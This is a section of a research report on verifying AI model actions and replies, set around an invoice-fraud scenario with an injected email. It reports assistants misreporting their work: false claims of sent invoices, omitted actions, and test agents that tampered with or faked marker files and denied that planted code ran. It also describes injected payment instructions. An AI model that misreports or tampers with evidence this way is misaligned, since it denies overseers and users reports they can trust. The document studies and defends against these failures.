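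### Status taken from records

The owner's other problem was an assistant that said it had forwarded the invoice when it had not. If the platform keeps a suitable log, it can report for itself whether the invoice was forwarded. LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, records each permitted call before the tool runs and later marks it as successful, failed or unknown. A call is marked unknown if, for example, the connection breaks before the mail server answers. LeanGuard does not repeat such a call automatically, because the first attempt may have worked.

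Code could use this log to show the owner "Forward invoice to bookkeeper: blocked, not sent". It should list every state-changing call, whether or not the model mentions it. It should also show when there were no such calls, so that the owner can see if the assistant never tried to forward the invoice.

An assistant's own report usually leaves out most of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,851 programming sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Few users would want to read about every call, but reports on sessions that later needed human correction left out just as much as the others, so a programmer could not use the amount of detail to tell which work to check. The further an assistant departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the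 plan instead of what it had done.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, using a language model to judge the harder cases. In a sample of 99 claims, the model labeled 66 as supported by the log, while a person found support for only 36, so they drew no conclusion from the measurement. A status line avoids this problem if code copies the outcome directly from the log.

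But the log can show only that a call ran. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a programmer reported that tables were missing from a database. The assistant added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist. A log would have shown the edit as successful. When the programmer restarted the server, the same errors came back, because the assistant's code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

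*AgentSWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which assistants build other assistants. It checks claims against the state of the system and the output files as well as the log, because a log entry marked finished does not prove that the workspace reached the intended state.

The final state of the file system can mislead too. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file could run in place of the software module an assistant meant to load. The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but some assistants deleted or overwrote the marker, and one wrote its own report to the marker's location although the code had never run. The researchers needed an independent history of the file system to tell these cases apart. The assistants' final reports mentioned the security issue in only 13 of the 62 runs in which the planted code ran,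 and some of those reports falsely denied that it had run.

Two other designs keep more than a list of calls. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to its evidence, the call that produced it and the state of the source at the time, so that an auditor can replay the steps. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) also requires a fixed set of records, which makes omissions visible. In the workshop, this set could be the nine messages that the initial search returned. If the assistant had opened only six, the platform could show "6 of 9 messages opened" beneath the reply.

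Neither record would show the owner whether her supplier has been paid. A log entry for the forwarded invoice shows that the email went out, but the bookkeeper may not have read it. The owner needs the bank's record to check the payment.

### Confirmation screens built from the exact call

An approver who reads only the model's description of a call may approve something different from what will run. To prevent this, the platform can build the confirmation screen from the call itself. Sankar and colleagues designed the procedure for LeanGuard as follows:

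1. The assistant proposes a call, such as a payment.
2. The platform builds a proposal that contains the action, its arguments, the resource it affects, an identifier for the current state of the relevant records, and the details that the user will see.
3. The user confirms the proposal on a screen that the assistant doesn't control.
4. The firewall accepts the confirmation only if it matches the proposal in every respect and nobody has revoked or already used it.

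If the owner confirms a payment of 4,800 euros to the account ending in 4417, the assistant cannot use her confirmation to pay a different account, change the amount or pay twice. Her confirmation also becomes invalid if the policy depends on the supplier's stored account and someone changes that account before the payment runs.

Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped in its tests on τ²-bench, 338 were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation. In those tests, a separate model stood in for a person using a confirmation screen. It worked from the proposal, the conversation and the results of earlier calls, and it sometimes produced a wrong confirmation. LeanGuard's proof also doesn't cover how an ordinary chat message becomes a recorded consent. If the owner types "fine, go ahead" after the assistant has mentioned two payments, software has to guess which one she means,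 so a button on the screen is safer.

Millstone and colleagues describe a separate channel for approvals, which also works when the approver is not the person using the assistant. The boundary software holds the call, and the assistant sees only that it is pending. An authorised person decides through the separate channel, which the assistant can neither read nor forge. The approver can release the call but cannot alter it. If nobody decides before the deadline, the software denies the call. In one example, the software holds a change to a critical support ticket for up to an hour so that the engineer on duty can decide.

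There is little evidence for this channel. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which uses the channel in its product. They report that the product ties each approval to a fingerprint of the request, the approver's identity and the version of the policy, but they did not evaluate any of this. The prototype they released can hold a call but never resumes it.

GitHub Copilot Chat already uses simpler approval prompts. In a common code editor, it runs read-only tools without asking and has the user approve other calls, according to Kolluri and colleagues. To reduce the number of prompts, the researchers let an assistant ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls. On the AgentDojo benchmark, their assistant needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES.

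That figure comes from counting the calls that would have needed a person's approval and assuming the person would say yes. A user who endorses the email also loses the main advantage of a screen built from the exact call, because she approves the text before the assistant has decided what to do with it. If an attacker has added an eleventh item and she overlooks it, the assistant can carry it out without asking again.

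### The invoice reply rebuilt

Suppose the owner's platform uses all these parts, along with her list of supplier accounts. Her mailbox contains the genuine invoice and the attacker's note. She asks what she has to pay and receives this reply:

| What the owner reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| You have one bill to pay, from your timber supplier. | The model |
| Invoice from the supplier's usual address: "4,800 euros, due Friday, account ending in 4417" | Quotation and sender copied by code |
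| Message from an address not on your supplier list: "Please pay open invoices into the account ending in 9082" | Quotation and sender copied by code |
| Account on file for this supplier: ending in 4417 | The supplier list |
| The account ending in 9082 is not on file. | A comparison by code |
| 9 of 9 messages opened. No payments made, no messages sent. | The tool log |

The owner now knows that there are two accounts and which one is on file, so she has a reason to phone her supplier before she pays.

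The comparison should not depend on which passages the model quotes. If code checked only those passages, the warning would still appear when the model quoted only the attacker's note, but not when it quoted neither message and wrote the account ending in 9082 in its first sentence. European account numbers have a fixed format with check digits, so code can find them in all nine messages and in the model's own text, and mark any that are not on the list. This works without a model, although it would miss a number in a picture and would mark every new supplier's account.

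If the owner lets the assistant pay, the confirmation screen should include the same comparison, because an accurate description of the call would not by itself show that the account is new.

### What the model still decides

The rest of the reply depends on what the model selects. The model could quote the varnish supplier exactly as saying "After six months, 31 had no water marks" and leave out the next sentence, about the nine tabletops near radiators. Showing the neighbouring sentences would fix that omission, but might still leave out the warning about food, which comes two sentences later.

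Sometimes the missing context is in another document. The timber supplier's three reminders about 4,800 euros could all be quoted exactly, even though the owner owes only 4,200 after last month's credit. A record would do better here, because code can show the balance from her bookkeeping system. But someone has to enter the credit first, and the platform has to show the balance, not the invoice, when she asks what she owes.

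The tool log has a similar weakness when a filter removes messages before the assistant receives them. Millstone and colleagues warn that an assistant may assume it has seen everything. If the filter hid two of eleven messages, the line "9 of 9 messages opened" would be accurate but would mislead the owner. But mentioning the hidden messages could reveal that protected data exists.

Many questions can't be answered by showing a record. If the owner asks whether the new varnish is worth trying, code can supply the price, the delivery date and the supplier's own account of the test. Code can't look up whether 31 tabletops out of 40 is good enough for her customers, so the recommendation has to come from the model or from her.

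## What readers do with warnings, labels and sources

A platform can warn the workshop owner that the account ending in 9082 is not on file, but this helps only if she notices the warning and phones her supplier. The warning should also not discourage her from paying honest invoices. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They measure the two separately because a reader who rejects everything is never deceived but gets no benefit from her assistant.

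### Measuring acceptance and rejection

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, count only cases in which the advice conflicts with the reader's own first answer:

acceptance of correct advice = times the reader switched to better advice / all times the advice was better

rejection of wrong advice = times the reader did not follow worse or equally wrong advice / all times the advice was no better

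In one study, 400 Americans answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong.

One group saw plain advice. Each of the other groups saw a general disclaimer, red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, or an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the reasoning questions. The last two columns show the measured rates applied to 100 pieces of conflicting advice.

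| Presentation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions if 50 of 100 are correct | Right decisions if 90 of 100 are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 64 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57 | 53 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting made participants more suspicious of all the advice. When half the advice is wrong, the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice and the harm of rejecting more correct advice almost cancel out. When 90% is correct, the reader makes 11 more bad decisions than with plain advice, because she rejects more correct advice. This kind of warning therefore does more harm as the assistant gets more accurate. However, the fall in accepted correct advice could be due to chance, so the last column illustrates the problem but doesn't predict the size of the loss.

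Counting decisions also treats all mistakes as equal, though the owner might prefer ten needless phone calls to one payment to a thief. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a reply can be partly correct, which complicates all such measurements. In the invoice fraud, the owner should accept the amount and the due date and doubt only the account.

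### General disclaimers

A disclaimer should remind the reader that any reply may be wrong. The one Bo and colleagues used told participants to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. On the reasoning questions, it was the only measure that reliably improved the balance between accepting correct advice and accepting wrong advice. It did not reliably improve that balance for the jars. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, since people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

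Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no effect from a prominent warning. They gave 186 medical students three cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, students read a message attributed to ChatGPT that gave arguments for the other, with or without the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

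This result is weaker than the title suggests. The students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning could do little to reduce how often they followed it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. And because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial measured how readily students changed their minds, not whether they were right to.

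*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 experiments on how people use AI advice. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, but the evidence is still limited. For the owner, such a description might be a note beside the account number that the assistant cannot tell whether a change of bank is genuine.

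A disclaimer can reassure people. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a survey of 52 people in which some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest about its limits. The survey was small and exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that this happens often.

### Source links

A link should make a claim easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and got half of them wrong.

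| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was correct | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links alone improved both rates, which few other measures have done. An explanation made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Most assistants explain their answers by default, so the last two rows are closer to ordinary use, and the links helped less in those rows. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

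Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked still answered wrongly 63% of the time, although the sources were all real and mostly accurate.

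In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), links made people trust AI answers more and made them more willing to share them, and broken or invented links worked as well as valid ones. The participants, a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines.

The two experiments are compatible. Li and Aral measured trust, not whether participants could tell true answers from false ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, anyone who opened a link could find useful evidence, which an invented link can't provide. Links to real pages that don't support the claim are much more common than invented links, and they probably also reassure people who never open them.

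### How often people click in ordinary use

People click even less outside experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches made by 900 American adults over a month. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
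| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Summaries appear more often for questions than for other searches, which could explain part of the gap between the columns. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an analysis with the same figures, found that the differences remained after it accounted for features of the query. The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew Research Center repeated the searches some weeks later and recorded at most three sources per summary.

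Click rates on sources don't measure error rates, because someone who only wants to know how long a film lasts has little reason to open a source. But if a summary contains a scammer's phone number, as one did for the cruise passenger Alex Rivlin, a provider cannot expect most readers to catch the error by opening the links beneath it.

### Excerpts beside the summary

An excerpt should let readers see the original words without opening another page, and there is some reason to expect them to look. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which includes a user study of chat assistants, found that participants hovered over references to preview them more often than they clicked them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants often accepted an answer without doing either.

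*Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of showing sources to people writing essays with an assistant, including hover previews, collapsible panels and a sidebar. The display affected how long participants spent reading, but every group cited about 5.4 or 5.5 sources per essay. Citation counts don't measure whether anyone caught a mistake, so the experiment leaves open whether excerpts make readers more accurate.

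An accident in the experiment by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison rests on only three questions, and most participants agreed despite the contradictions. Still, it suggests that the owner is more likely to hesitate if she sees 4417 and 9082 side by side than if one is behind a link.

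### Labels on text from unknown senders

A label such as "from an address not on your supplier list" should make the reader doubt that message but not the others. In principle, this is better than a general disclaimer, which gives her no way to tell a real invoice from a fraudulent one.

None of the 18 experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed tested a sender label. In the closest one, researchers warned people in advance that AI was an unreliable source. People then trusted AI less in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. A sender label might do better because it appears next to the claim, but this experiment is not evidence that it would.

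*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) offers a design that researchers could adapt. In that trial, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless ones. One group saw an AI agent's verdict on every email, and another saw none. The researchers deliberately included some wrong verdicts.

A test of sender labels would similarly need an honest message from a new address and a fraudulent one from a supplier's own mailbox. The fraudulent message would carry no warning. If participants trusted it more because other messages had warnings, the labels would prevent some frauds but make others more likely to succeed.

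### Marks of uncertainty

An assistant can express doubt with a number, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". According to *U-Lens* (2026), these signals can help readers notice unreliable passages and decide how much to rely on them and whether to check further. In experiments, the effects have been much less consistent.

In a reasoning test by Bo and colleagues, participants accepted wrong advice less often when it was highlighted, but they also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Li and Aral found that colour marks lowered trust even when some were green to show high confidence. Participants who saw the marks also clicked less and spent less time on the results, although a mark of doubt ought to prompt more checking.

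*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a different pattern, in which marks on individual words made participants agree with the AI more often. Marks on the relations between parts of an answer did not change agreement, but participants who saw them opened fewer links and made fewer web searches, possibly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. These experiments used different tasks and marks, so designers can't assume a mark will have the intended effect without testing it on users.

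The marks may also be in the wrong place when an attacker has planted the text. A model's confidence reflects how clearly its sources state something, and the attacker's note states the new account number clearly. The assistant could mark 9082 as certain and a genuine but badly scanned invoice as doubtful.

### A pause before a payment

A forced pause, which designers call friction, should come before a step the reader cannot easily undo. The implied answer that Bo and colleagues tested is one form of friction, because participants had to work out the advice before they could follow it.

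On the reasoning questions, this raised the rejection of wrong advice from 44% to 63%. In the jar task, participants had to finish a calculation themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, rejection of bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, but acceptance of good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to their first attempt, these participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those given plain advice. Many apparently decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

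More time didn't reliably lead to better decisions. Readers took little longer with the disclaimer than with plain advice, and did best with it on the reasoning questions. A thirty-second countdown before a transfer would probably help the owner little, because it would give her no new information. For a new account only, a screen asking whether she has phoned the supplier on a number from an old invoice would direct her to better evidence. None of the experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues tested a pause before a payment, so its effect is unknown.

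The platform also can't add a pause when the owner calls a number from a false security alert, like the one planted in Gemini's summary, or when she makes a payment at her bank. The bank could add its own pause to the payment.

### The time budget

Every check takes time, and people use summaries to save it. Let s be the time to read the summary, c the time to check all of it, f the share that the reader checks, and t the time to read the originals. The summary saves time only if

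s + f·c < t.

Suppose the owner would need six minutes to read the nine messages but only half a minute to read the summary. The summary makes eight claims, and each takes a minute to check, so c is eight minutes. A minute per claim is a reasonable guess for a short answer, because participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not.

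| Claims checked | Share checked (f) | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Two | 25% | 2.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Five | 62.5% | 5.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| All eight | 100% | 8.5 minutes | −2.5 minutes |

Checking every claim would take her longer than reading her mail. She keeps most of the benefit if she checks only two, but if she picks them at random, she has only a 25% chance of checking the account number. Checking the account number and the amount takes the same two minutes and covers the claims that could cost her the most.

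Checking a claim is worth more when an error would cost more. Suppose one claim in 200 is wrong and a one-minute check always catches the error. Checking the account number before she pays 4,800 euros then saves her 24 euros on average. If a mistake about the delivery notice would cost her 5 euros in wasted time, checking that claim saves her 2.5 cents on average.

She also has to phone her supplier to check the account number. The call might take five minutes, but she would have to make it even if she had read the note herself, so it adds the same amount to both sides of the inequality.

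Summaries of longer documents leave more time for checking. If a lease takes an hour to read and its summary takes two minutes, the owner can spend five minutes checking each of three important clauses and still save 43 minutes.

The formula doesn't account for omissions, such as the missing warning about varnish and food. An owner who makes chopping boards should read the varnish supplier's message herself, even though the summary was supposed to save her that time.

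### Who is responsible for checking

One view is that users must verify what an assistant tells them, because they make the final decision and know what they will do with the answer, which the provider often does not. Courts have taken this view of lawyers. Blanchard and colleagues cite several who faced sanctions for filing AI-invented citations, which the courts treated as a failure of professional verification. A public database listed 1,434 cases of AI-invented material in legal proceedings by May 2026, so awareness of the problem has not stopped it.

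The opposing view is that a company cannot sell a product to save people reading and then rely on them to read everything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues add that advertising can undo a disclaimer, because a customer who hears that a tool is reliable has less reason to check its answers.

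Training does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. If physicians with this training miss errors in their own field, a furniture maker will probably also miss some in her mail.

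The two views conflict less when readers have only a limited amount to check. Lawyers have a professional duty to read the cases they cite, and there are few enough citations for them to do it. A provider that tells the workshop owner to verify every reply in full is asking her to replace six minutes of reading with eight and a half minutes of work. It is more reasonable to expect her to phone before she pays into a new account, if the product shows her that the account is new.
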